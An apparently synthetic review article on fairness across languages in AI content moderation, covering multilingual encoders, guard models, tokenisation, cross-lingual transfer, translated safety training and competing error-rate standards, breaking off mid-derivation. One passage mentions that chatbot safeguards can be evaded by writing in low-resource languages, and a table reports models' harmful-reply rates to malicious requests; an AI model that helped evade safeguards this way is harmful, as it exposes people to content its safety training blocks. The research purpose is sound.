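# Fairness across languages in AI content moderation: how well pretrained multilingual models serve underrepresented languages

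## Content moderation, language models and underrepresented languages

Content moderation is how an online platform decides which posts break its rules and what to do about them. The platform may delete a post, show it to fewer people or suspend the account behind it. Large platforms receive more posts than staff could read, so software screens many of them first. Increasingly, that software is a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text which words tend to go together. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, list moderation among the uses in which large language models have become ordinary infrastructure.

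These models make more mistakes in some languages than in others, and the badly served languages include some with tens of millions of speakers. A platform that wants to moderate Tamil or Swahili can use a model already trained on general text in a hundred languages, with little or no change. Or it can collect local posts, pay speakers to label them, and train the model further, which costs more. Much of the research on fairness across languages is relevant to deciding when the cheaper option is good enough.

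### One post, from detection to appeal

Suppose somebody in Chennai comments "super-a-irukku" under a friend's video. The phrase is Tamil with an English word inside it, and it is praise. The platform may examine the comment because another user reports it or because its software flags it. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a piece of content is, say, hate speech, and a different system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers (Meta, *How enforcement technology works*, 2022).

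The model usually scores how likely a comment is to break a rule, and the platform acts on comments that score above a threshold it has chosen. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) announced more automatic removal where there was an "extremely high likelihood of violation", which amounts to a high threshold. With a lower threshold, the system would catch more abuse but also delete more comments like the one from Chennai.

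Platforms can send doubtful cases to human reviewers if they have reviewers who read the language. According to Meta's undated page *Detecting violations*, the company has over 15,000 reviewers, who work in more than 80 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Meta's systems also improve by learning from thousands of reviewers' decisions. If a language has no reviewers, then probably nobody corrects individual mistakes, and the model has no corrections to learn from.

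In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) gives users a legal right to appeal when a platform deletes their post. The platform must give them a statement of reasons, including whether software detected the post and whether software played a part in the decision. Users have at least six months to complain, and Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the response, so a platform cannot rely on automation alone. Rules vary elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta is trying out newer systems that run on large language models, but users can still appeal to the company, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

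The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows about 3.8 billion moderation decisions in 180 days, 43% of them fully automated. Most of the decisions have nothing to do with anybody's speech. According to Maynard's *DSA statements of reasons*, Google Shopping alone accounts for the large majority, and nearly all of its decisions are about product listings.

### The software that judges

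The crudest tool is a keyword list, which flags any post that contains a listed word. Lists are cheap but work poorly when translated into other languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a list covering more than fifty languages, which its makers built semi-automatically by translating from an Italian source. A list also cannot distinguish a slur from a complaint about that slur.

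A trained classifier uses labelled examples instead of the list. People label posts as harmful or harmless, and the program learns which features go with each label. Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) write in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* that five years earlier, social media companies generally built a separate classifier for each language and type of harm. Under that approach, companies could not build a classifier for a language without labelled posts.

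A multilingual encoder is a language model that converts text in many languages into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, which a small classifier then uses to label each text. XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R) encodes text in 100 languages with a single set of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Meta has claimed that the model can detect harmful content in over 100 languages.

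A platform can use a general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, instead of a separate classifier. The platform writes its policy in plain language, puts it in the prompt with the post, and asks the model whether the post breaks the policy. To change a rule, the platform edits the policy text, whereas a classifier would need newly labeled data. The request is zero-shot if the prompt contains no worked examples and few-shot if it contains a few. Nicholas and Bhatia note that vendors were already selling moderation with OpenAI's GPT-4 by 2023. Some smaller models only label content, such as CoPE (short for "content policy evaluator"), which *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) mentions as a possible way to avoid depending on a handful of big AI firms.

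A guard model is a language model trained further to label text as safe or unsafe. PolyGuard reportedly covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard 119. Developers built both to screen what users ask chatbots, so using them to judge social media posts goes beyond their intended purpose, as Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge about their own tests.

People can get round a chatbot's safeguards by writing in a low-resource language. Those safeguards limit what a model writes, while moderation uses a model to judge what somebody else has written. Both tasks require the model to recognise harm in the language at hand, but a chatbot that complies with a harmful request is poor evidence of how often a platform deletes harmless comments.

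### Pretraining and adaptation

Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from general, unlabelled text. To pretrain an encoder, the training program hides random words in a sentence and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at guessing them. Chatbot models mostly learn by guessing the next word instead. *Taxi1500* (2023), a paper on text classification in 1,500 languages, describes an extra task used to train XLM, the forerunner of XLM-R. The program also hid words in pairs of translated sentences, so that the model could use the English sentence to help guess the words missing from the other.

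XLM-R's training text came from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. Its developers used one snapshot for English and twelve for the other languages, which greatly increased the amount of text in languages such as Burmese and Swahili. But an encoder of this type usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of training text, according to *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the paper that introduced the model.

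After pretraining, XLM-R can fill gaps in Swahili text, but it cannot sort Swahili posts into abusive and harmless because its training did not include those categories. Developers have to adapt it first. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on labelled examples of the task. In continued pretraining, they repeat the gap-filling exercise on unlabelled local text, such as Swahili social media posts. Few-shot prompting adds examples to the prompt but does not change the model's weights, so a chatbot model used this way still counts as pretrained only.

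Developers can adapt a model to the task without adapting it to the language. For example, they might fine-tune XLM-R on abusive English posts and run it on Swahili ones, hoping that what it learned in English carries over. Such methods are attractive because they need plenty of unlabelled text in every language but labels in only some, as Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) explain in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. Guard models are in a similar position, because their multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translations of English. So when a vendor reports that a model handles Swahili out of the box, it is worth asking what data it was trained on. English labels and machine-translated Swahili labels are both much better than nothing, but neither is as good as posts that Swahili speakers wrote and labelled.

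Most platforms fine-tune one of a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a handful of firms produce. Wisniak warns that a bias from the original training spreads to every platform that fails to correct it.

### Which languages are underrepresented

A language variety is underrepresented if it is scarce in the data models learn from, however many people speak it. The more common term, "low-resource language", is narrower and refers to a language with little digital text and few labelled examples. To measure this scarcity, Joshi and colleagues sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes, using Wikipedia pages as a proxy for unlabelled text and entries in two large catalogues of language data as a proxy for labelled text.

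| Class | Data situation | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Virtually no text of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
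| 4, "Underdogs" | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5, "Winners" | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

The classes are six years old and are based on counts of datasets, without any check of their quality, but they remain useful as a rough guide. They also show why pretraining cannot help every language. Class 0 languages have almost no data to pretrain on, so they fall further behind as pretraining improves results for other languages.

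A language can have many speakers and still be poorly supplied with resources. The paper opens with a riddle that illustrates this, using two unnamed national languages that the team's conference slides identify as Dutch and Somali. Dutch has 29 million speakers and Somali 18 million, but Dutch had about 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the catalogues, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two entries.

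Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, estimates that Swahili has over 100 million speakers, yet it is in class 2 alongside Irish. Joshi and colleagues count only 18 million, presumably because they leave out second-language speakers. Tamil has over 80 million speakers and is the seventeenth most spoken language in the world, but Bhatia and Elswah (2025), in *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, still class it as low-resource. They note that 16 papers submitted to the field's main conference mentioned Hindi and one mentioned Tamil.

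Part of the reason is political. In 1956 Sri Lanka made Sinhala its sole national language, which held back the production of Tamil text. In 1981 a fire at the Jaffna Library destroyed some 97,000 volumes, which can no longer be scanned.

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) examined the relation between speakers and technology on a much larger scale, by counting the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained about 30% of the variation in the number of models (with both on a logarithmic scale). Nigerian Pidgin, with around 85 million speakers, had ten models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many as Igbo, with 31 million. Because a model on Hugging Face may be bad, these counts are better evidence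 of the attention a language receives than of the quality of its models.

Data can also be scarce for particular varieties of a language. Swahili varies by country, and "shoga", which can mean a friend in Tanzania, more likely means a gay man in Kenya. A model trained mostly on Kenyan posts could mistake a Tanzanian greeting for a remark about somebody's sexuality.

Code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one message, is a separate difficulty. The comment from Chennai, for example, contains "super-a-irukku", which is unlikely to appear in a collection of English text or of formal written Tamil. Tamil speakers told Bhatia and Elswah that many people, especially young people, ordinarily write this way online.

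Romanised text uses Latin letters for a language usually written in another script, as when a Hindi speaker types "kya" for क्या ("what"). The Hindi sentences in the tests by Sabadin and colleagues were romanised, but the keyword list's Hindi words were in their native script, and the list flagged none of the sentences, hateful or harmless. A chart of wrongful flags alone would have shown no errors for Hindi, even though the list missed every hateful sentence.

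### Two harms and how to count them

Moderation systems can harm speakers of a poorly served language by taking down harmless posts or by leaving up abuse aimed at them. Nicholas and Bhatia describe a classifier that developers had trained on only a few examples of an Arabic dialect. It misjudged words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the platform took down Arabic posts by and for LGBTQ+ people on a large scale. They also give a hypothetical example of a system leaving up abuse. A model that has learned from English to associate doves with peace may apply that association to *uso*, the Basque word for dove, and so fail to flag it when people use it as a homophobic insult, as they often do.

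The same community can experience both too little moderation and too much. Tamil speakers told Bhatia and Elswah that their feeds were full of abuse in Tamil, and that they suspected Tamil speech was being removed unfairly. These accounts are perceptions, and measuring error rates requires having competent people label a set of posts, then comparing their labels with the system's decisions. The example below uses invented counts for 1,000 posts in each language, of which 100 are harmful.

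| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| Language B | 40 | 60 | 135 | 765 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system wrongly flags. It is 5% in language A (45 of 900) and 15% in language B. The miss rate is the share of harmful posts that the system fails to flag, 20% in A and 60% in B. Recall is the share of harmful posts that it does flag, 80% in A and 40% in B. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful. It is 64% in A (80 of 125) and 23% in B (40 of 175), so more than three in four flags in B are mistakes. The error gap between the two languages is 10 percentage points for false positives and 40 for misses.

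Plain accuracy hides most of this. A system that never flagged anything would be right about 90% of the posts in either language. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for harmful posts in language A is 0.71. Macro F1 averages this with the score for harmless posts (0.96) to give 0.84, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. In language B, macro F1 is 0.59. Macro F1 is convenient for ranking systems but poor for judging fairness, because readers cannot tell from a single number whether a community suffers from wrongful removals or from abuse that stays up.

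All these figures depend on the threshold. If the platform raises it for language B, it removes fewer harmless posts but leaves more abuse up, and lowering it does the opposite. When the underlying scores are bad, no threshold makes both kinds of error rare. AUC measures the quality of the scores themselves. It is the probability that a random harmful post scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Moderation in a language with a good AUC can still make many errors if the platform chose the threshold for English.

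AUC does not show how much precision falls when harmful posts are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts in language A were harmful, and the system kept its 80% recall and 5% false positive rate, it would flag 8 harmful posts and about 50 harmless ones. Precision would drop from 64% to 14%, with no change in AUC. Average precision does reflect this difference. To compute it, one sorts the posts from highest to lowest score, records the precision at each harmful post, and averages those values, which gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of harmful posts, which is 0.10 with the counts in the table and 0.01 in the rarer case. An average precision of 0.3 can therefore be mediocre or rather good, depending on the share of harmful posts.

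## Theory: why one multilingual model learns some languages better than others

A pretrained multilingual model uses one set of parameters and one vocabulary for all its languages. Several features of the training process tend to make it worse at Tamil than at English, though developers don't intend this. Most experiments on these causes measure how well a model predicts text or answers general test questions. They are good evidence about why models learn languages unequally, but much weaker evidence about how many Tamil comments a platform will wrongly delete.

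### Unequal shares of training text

If nearly every batch of pretraining text is in English, nearly every adjustment to the parameters improves the model's English. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), for example, covers models for eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, including English. Sampling its web corpus in proportion to each language's word count would have made English 94.3% of the training text.

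Developers usually soften the imbalance by raising each language's size to a power below one:

p(L) = |L|^(1/τ) / Σ |L′|^(1/τ)

Here |L| is the number of words available in language L, the sum runs over all languages, and p(L) is the chance that the next piece of training text comes from L. When the temperature τ is 1, languages are sampled in proportion to their word counts, and as τ grows their shares become more equal. XLM-R used an exponent of 0.3, so τ was about 3.3. If there were 943 words of English for every word of some smaller language, training with XLM-R's exponent would draw about eight words of English for each word of the smaller language.

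The choice of exponent favours some languages over others. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* tests different values on a 100-language model trained on Wikipedia. Raising the exponent improved results in English and French but worsened them in Swahili and Urdu. The developers chose 0.3 because it gave the best overall performance.

The formula cannot create new text, so training repeats a small language's text many times. *UniMax* (2023) proposes a cap on these repeats. *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (2023) reports that without a cap, the model can overfit the small languages, fitting quirks of their few texts, before it has finished learning English.

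Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put the diminishing returns into a formula. Let U be the number of distinct tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes) available in a language, and D the number that the model reads, repeats included. Once D exceeds U, the text is worth only this many fresh tokens:

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ comes from fitting the formula to training runs. However large D becomes, the value never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ), so eventually another pass over the same Swahili web pages adds almost nothing. The pages may also be of poor quality. Nicholas and Bhatia note that web text in low-resource languages is more often machine-translated or labeled as the wrong language by detection software.

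*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) tested whether English harms other languages by crowding them out. The study trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages and measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, loss in the other languages stayed fairly stable until English made up about 40% of the text, and then it rose. In separate runs that kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, English could reach 60% of the total without hurting the rest.

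This is strong evidence, because the researchers changed one quantity at a time. It suggests that models do poorly in Tamil mainly because they have too little Tamil training text, and that deleting English text without replacing it would help little. Changing the order of training may not help much either. *Order Matters* found that starting with English and then training on five languages together helped Gujarati, Gaelic and Swahili. But when Foroutan and colleagues tried several staged orders in models with 3 billion parameters, the non-English languages reached about the same loss as without staging.

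### The curse of multilinguality

A model stores everything it learns in a fixed number of parameters. Related languages can share some of them, since much of what a model learns about Spanish is useful for Portuguese, but each language also has its own words and grammar. Past some point, each added language leaves less capacity for the others, which XLM-R's developers called the curse of multilinguality.

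They showed this on XNLI, a test in 15 languages of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Training on 15 languages instead of 7 improved accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. Adding more languages then lowered it, and the 100-language model averaged 67.7%, compared with 71.8% for the 7-language model. The developers then made the models wider, which adds parameters. A wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but an even wider 100-language model still lagged, partly because a vocabulary of fixed size had to serve more languages. Since adding parameters recovered much of the lost accuracy, limited capacity was probably the cause.

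How bad the curse is in larger models is less clear. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) covered 250 languages but used models of at most 45 million parameters, and acknowledges that larger ones are less likely to run out of room. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters and fitted this equation for the loss in each language:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

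K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the language in question. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other letters are constants. They estimated φ at 0.11, which is positive, so a model needs more parameters as it covers more languages. They estimated ψ at −0.04, which is negative, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when others are present.

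To serve four times as many languages without loss of quality, a developer would need 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, or 32% less text per language. Total computation would rise about 3.8 times. By this estimate the curse of multilinguality is mild, but the equation assumes that every language supplies the same amount of text, and Tamil is short of text.

Foroutan and colleagues doubt that the number of languages matters much. They held English at 40% of 100 billion tokens and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When they sampled the other languages in proportion to their size, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With τ at 3.3, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and loss in the other languages rose by up to about 0.1. They attribute these increases to finite model capacity and the oversampling of noisy text. However, their results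 for other languages are weighted averages over large groups, which can stay stable even when a small language does badly. *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) also found no significant curse of multilinguality, but it only compared training on English alone with training on English, French, German and Spanish.

Together, the experiments suggest that the curse is mostly a problem for small models. It still matters for moderation because XLM-R is small, with at most 550 million parameters.

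### Tokenisation

Before a model can process a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Frequent English words soon become single tokens, while words in a language that is rare in the sample stay split into several tokens.

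An English-heavy tokeniser would probably turn "It is raining" into three tokens, because all three words are common. The Tamil sentence, மழை பெய்கிறது, has only two words, but the standard encoding stores each of its 12 letters and signs as three bytes, which makes 37 bytes with the space. A tokeniser that had learned nothing about Tamil would therefore produce 37 tokens. Most multilingual tokenisers have learned at least some Tamil characters and do better than this worst case. Typing the sentence in Latin letters ("mazhai peygirathu") cuts it to 17 bytes, but a tokeniser is still likely to split an unusual spelling into fragments.

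Providers charge by the token, and computation grows with the number of tokens. A Tamil comment is split into more tokens than its English translation, so it costs more to check. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, cite a figure of up to 5.6 times the cost for users of non-Latin scripts. The extra tokens also make learning harder, because a billion training tokens hold fewer sentences in Tamil than in English. The model can attach a meaning directly to a slur that is a single token, but if the slur is split into nine bytes, the model has to recognise a combination of units that also appear in hundreds of harmless words.

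Some of the damage comes from tokenization rules written for English. *MoTo* (Altıntaş and Raffel, 2026) gives the example of a rule that splits off the 'd in contractions such as "she'd". It also splits the Turkish "Türkiye'de" ("in Turkey") into "Türkiye", "'d" and "e", cutting a grammatical ending in half. *MoTo* also points out that Gemma-2, a Google model, uses six vocabulary entries for versions of "hello". Vocabulary size matters too. XLM-R's developers had earlier shown that raising it from 32,000 to 256,000 entries, with total parameters held constant, added 2.8% to average XNLI accuracy.

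MoTo, short for "mixture of tokenisers", gives each of 21 languages its own tokeniser with 8,000 entries. The combined vocabulary has under 120,000 entries because languages with the same script share many of them. Software identifies a text's language and sends the text to the matching tokeniser, and one model processes the result. Altıntaş and Raffel found gains in 18 of the 21 languages, with no loss in English, in models with about a billion parameters. The gains were largest in languages with complex word forms or non-Latin scripts.

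They also trained tiny models to add numbers written out as words. The content was the same in all 21 languages, so unequal data could not explain differences. Tokenisers trained jointly on every language did much worse than plain bytes in languages with complicated number words, although bytes produce the longest sequences. Token counts alone therefore cannot explain the differences, and badly placed splits may do more harm than many splits.

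It is too early to tell how much this would help the languages that moderation serves worst. The 21 languages include Danish and Greek but not Tamil or Swahili. The method also requires knowing which language a text is in, which is a problem for phrases that mix two languages, such as "super-a-irukku".

### Cross-lingual transfer

A multilingual model can moderate Swahili, despite having little Swahili text and few labels, by using what it has learned from other languages. Nicholas and Bhatia illustrate this with the Turkish words for rain (*yağmur*) and umbrella (*şemsiye*). The two words may never appear together in the model's training text, but if it learns that each corresponds to an English word, it can connect them through English.

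A classifier can exploit the same connections. Fine-tuning a multilingual encoder on labelled English posts teaches it which regions of its vector space contain abuse. If a Swahili threat is near the English threats in that space, the classifier flags it without having seen a labelled Swahili post. The classifier will miss the threat or flag something harmless if pretraining has put the Swahili words in the wrong place.

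This works surprisingly well on general tests. XLM-R averaged 80.9% on XNLI in the cross-lingual setting, where a model learns the task from English examples. It improved on the accuracy of earlier XLM models by 15.7% in Swahili and 11.4% in Urdu. Its developers also included romanised Hindi in the training data and left out the label identifying the input language, so that the model could handle code-mixing better.

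Some languages benefit more than others from being trained alongside another language. Longpre and colleagues measured this by comparing a model trained on one language alone with a model trained half on that language and half on a partner. Their score is (84 − T) / 42, where T is the number of tokens, in billions, that the mixed model needs to match the single-language model's loss after 42 billion. If T is 84, the mixed model has trained on the same 42 billion tokens of the target language, so the partner has neither helped nor hurt and the score is zero. They measured the score directly for 80 pairs and estimated the remaining entries in a table of 1,444.

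Pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. Even with a shared script, the average partner slowed learning, although giving half the training to one other language is a harsher test than adding a few languages to a big mixture. Sharing a language family also helped, but less than sharing a script. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every partner.

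Foroutan and colleagues found relatedness less important. They compared English with Russian as the main helper language for two groups of languages, one Slavic and one written in Cyrillic. English and Russian worked about equally well until the helper made up more than half of the training text. From about 60%, when little text remained in the other languages, Russian was slightly better. Using both helpers gave the best results overall. A related helper may therefore matter most for languages with the least data, which are also the most likely to lack a well-resourced relative.

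The factors above affect general language ability. Moderation has a further limit, because a model can transfer from English only the associations that exist in English. A threat to burn down somebody's house means much the same in Swahili, but the Basque insult *uso* has no English counterpart, so a classifier that represents it as similar to "dove" will miss it.

### Safety training and translated examples

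After pretraining, chatbot developers train their models to avoid harmful output. A common method uses a reward model, which compares two answers to the same prompt and gives a higher score to the one people would prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce high-scoring answers. Platforms that use a chatbot as a moderator rely partly on what it learned about harm at this stage, much as guard models rely on their translated English examples.

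Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, describe safety training as mostly English, even in models pretrained on many languages. Translating the English examples into Hausa gives the model Hausa words for things that Americans find offensive, but it does not add insults that exist only in Hausa. Tests of social bias show the same gap. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers and found that researchers who adapted English tests to other societies had to add missing categories such as caste. None of the tests included Hausa or Javanese.

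Translated tests can also hide the problem because they omit the same local insults as the training data. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks, seven of which focused on low-resource languages.

Lucas and colleagues make the much stronger claim that safety training after pretraining cannot work in low-resource languages, because reward models reach only 49–50% accuracy in them, no better than chance, "regardless of model scale". Only one of the two studies they cite for this figure supports it.

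In *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen, Tan and colleagues machine-translated an English set of human preferences and used it to train a reward model based on LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. The reward model chose the preferred answer 63.3% of the time in five high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. An extra training technique raised these rates to 65.9% and 49.9%. These results come from a single model size, so they cannot show that scale makes no difference. If the translations into Kamba were bad enough, it may also have been impossible for anyone to tell which answer was better.

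The other study, *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), tested reward models in 23 languages. Average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored at least 81.9% in every language. The study did not include any of the five languages with near-chance results in the LLaMA-2 experiment, so it neither confirms nor refutes those results. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) reported accuracy mostly above 70% in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, which does not confirm or refute them either.

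There is good evidence that reward models do worse outside English, and *mR3* (2025) describes the gap as persistent. The claim that they perform near chance rests on one experiment with one model, and Lucas and colleagues themselves say it needs replication.

Shen and colleagues also measured how often the chatbot gave a harmful reply when it engaged with a malicious request at all:

| Version of LLaMA-2-7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
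|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuned on translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Then trained with the translated reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The gap was small at first, but safety training widened it because it worked much better in high-resource languages. The reward model undid part of the earlier progress even in those languages, which suggests it was weak overall.

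Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to pretraining, arguing that a model that is weak in Igbo cannot learn much from Igbo safety examples. This is plausible, but their direct test is not very convincing. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of the model with additional multilingual pretraining, and the rate of harmful replies fell by 2.4 percentage points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not change.

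However, labelled examples can apparently close most of the accuracy gap when a model already knows a language reasonably well. In an experiment by Lucas and colleagues on 50 English dialects, guard models and other safety classifiers averaged 82.8% accuracy on Standard American English and 67.1% on the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and cut the average gap to at most 0.2 points, though differences in miss rates of around 6 points remained for six dialect communities. Lucas and colleagues emphasise these remaining differences as a sign of what pretraining left out, but the near-disappearance of the average gap seems at least as important. English dialects are an easy case, though, and the result may not extend to Igbo.

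### The case for leaving it to scale

A developer could accept most of this and still see no need for dedicated work on each language. XLM-R's gains in Swahili and Urdu came from more web text and computation, without labelled examples in either language. Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages requires a roughly proportional increase in computation. Foroutan and colleagues found that English helps languages of other families, so improvements paid for by the English-speaking market may also benefit those languages.

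Reward models show this pattern too. In tests by Gureja and colleagues, general-purpose language models acting as judges performed about 3% worse on average in other languages than in English, while other kinds of reward model performed more than 8% worse. GPT-4 Turbo's scores in its best and worst languages differed by only 3.3 points, and much more capable models have since replaced it.

Lucas and colleagues reply that scaling helps most in languages that already have plenty of text, and that developers who test mainly in English will notice progress mainly in English. This argument is somewhat persuasive for languages with almost no text. For Hindi or Indonesian, the evidence so far supports the optimists, at least on tasks that translate well, but moderation depends unusually heavily on things that do not translate well.

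### Predictions

If the shortage of text is the main cause, error rates should follow the amount of text in a language more closely than its number of speakers. Moderation should be better in Dutch than in Somali by far more than their numbers of speakers would suggest. AUC should also be lower in the poorly served languages. If AUC were equal across languages and only the error rates differed, the cause would be the platform's thresholds, and much of the theory would be irrelevant.

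The capacity argument implies that larger models trained on the same text should have smaller gaps between languages, a prediction that can be checked in later tests of guard models. It also implies that a platform that replaces a large model with a small one saves money but serves its smaller languages worse.

Researchers can test the effects of tokenisation and transfer by writing the same sentence in its usual script and in Latin letters. The romanised version should benefit from using fewer bytes and sharing a script with English, but irregular spelling and a lack of training text should hurt it. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, but it predicts that the two versions will often get different scores, even though a speaker would read them as the same sentence.

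The limits of transfer suggest that models will detect abuse translated from English better than abuse written by local speakers. Missed abuse should mostly involve local slurs and coded references, and wrongful flags should mostly involve harmless words that resemble offensive ones in a language or dialect with more training data. If models detect both kinds of abuse equally well, translated training data is a smaller problem than its critics believe.

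Adapting a model to a language can show whether it lacks labelled examples or knowledge of the language itself. A few thousand posts labelled by native speakers should help a great deal in Indonesian, which has plenty of unlabelled text. In a language the model hardly knows, the same number of labels should help less until developers also continue pretraining on local text. Lucas and colleagues say it would count against their view if a reward model trained only on high-resource languages did just as well in low-resource ones.

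The boldest prediction is that scale should let newer pretrained models catch up with locally adapted ones, even on local slurs and code-mixed posts, without anyone collecting local labels.

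## Statistics: what equal treatment of language communities means and how to measure it

To test these predictions, researchers have to compare errors between languages, and they can define equal treatment in several ways. Most of these definitions come from debates about lending and criminal justice. Each sounds reasonable on its own, but a platform usually can't satisfy all of them at once.

### The candidate standards

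In the table, a and b are any two languages on a platform, FPR is the false positive rate, and γ and δ are limits that somebody has to choose.

| Standard | Requirement | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | FPR(a) = FPR(b) | Authors of harmless posts |
| Equal miss rates | Miss(a) = Miss(b) | Targets of abuse |
| Equalised odds | Both of the above | Both groups |
| Equal calibration | At every score, the same share of posts is harmful in a and b | Whoever acts on the scores |
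| Predictive parity | Precision(a) = Precision(b) | Whoever acts on the flags |
| F1 parity | F1(a) / F1(b) = 1 | People comparing models |
| Minimum standard | FPR ≤ γ and Miss ≤ δ in every language | The worst-served community |

The two error rates correspond to different rights. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) treats a wrongful removal as interference with freedom of expression and a miss as a failure to act against discriminatory content. A platform that sets a threshold therefore also decides how to weigh those rights against each other. Wisniak points out that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits discrimination based on language. However, the covenant binds states and does not specify which error rate to equalise.

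*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds. In moderation, this standard means that harmful posts have the same chance of being flagged in every language, and so do harmless posts. The paper also defines a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which covers only people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. The nearest equivalent in moderation is people who write harmless posts, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates across languages.

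Calibration concerns what a score means. A score is well calibrated if, among posts that receive a score of q, a share q is harmful:

P(harmful | score = q) = q

If this holds in both Swahili and English, a reviewer can take a score of 0.8 equally seriously in either language. Predictive parity is a similar condition on flagged posts as a whole. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker, and balanced error rates more to the people judged. For example, a platform deciding how many reviewers to hire wants to know what share of flags are mistakes, while a Tamil speaker would rather know how likely the platform is to delete a harmless comment.

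### Why the standards conflict

The trouble starts when harmful posts are more common in one language than in another, perhaps because an election has turned ugly in one country. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that ties the rates together. If p is the share of all posts that are harmful, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

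This follows from counting posts. The system correctly flags a share p × (1 − miss rate) of all posts, and for every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of all posts that are wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the share of harmless posts, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

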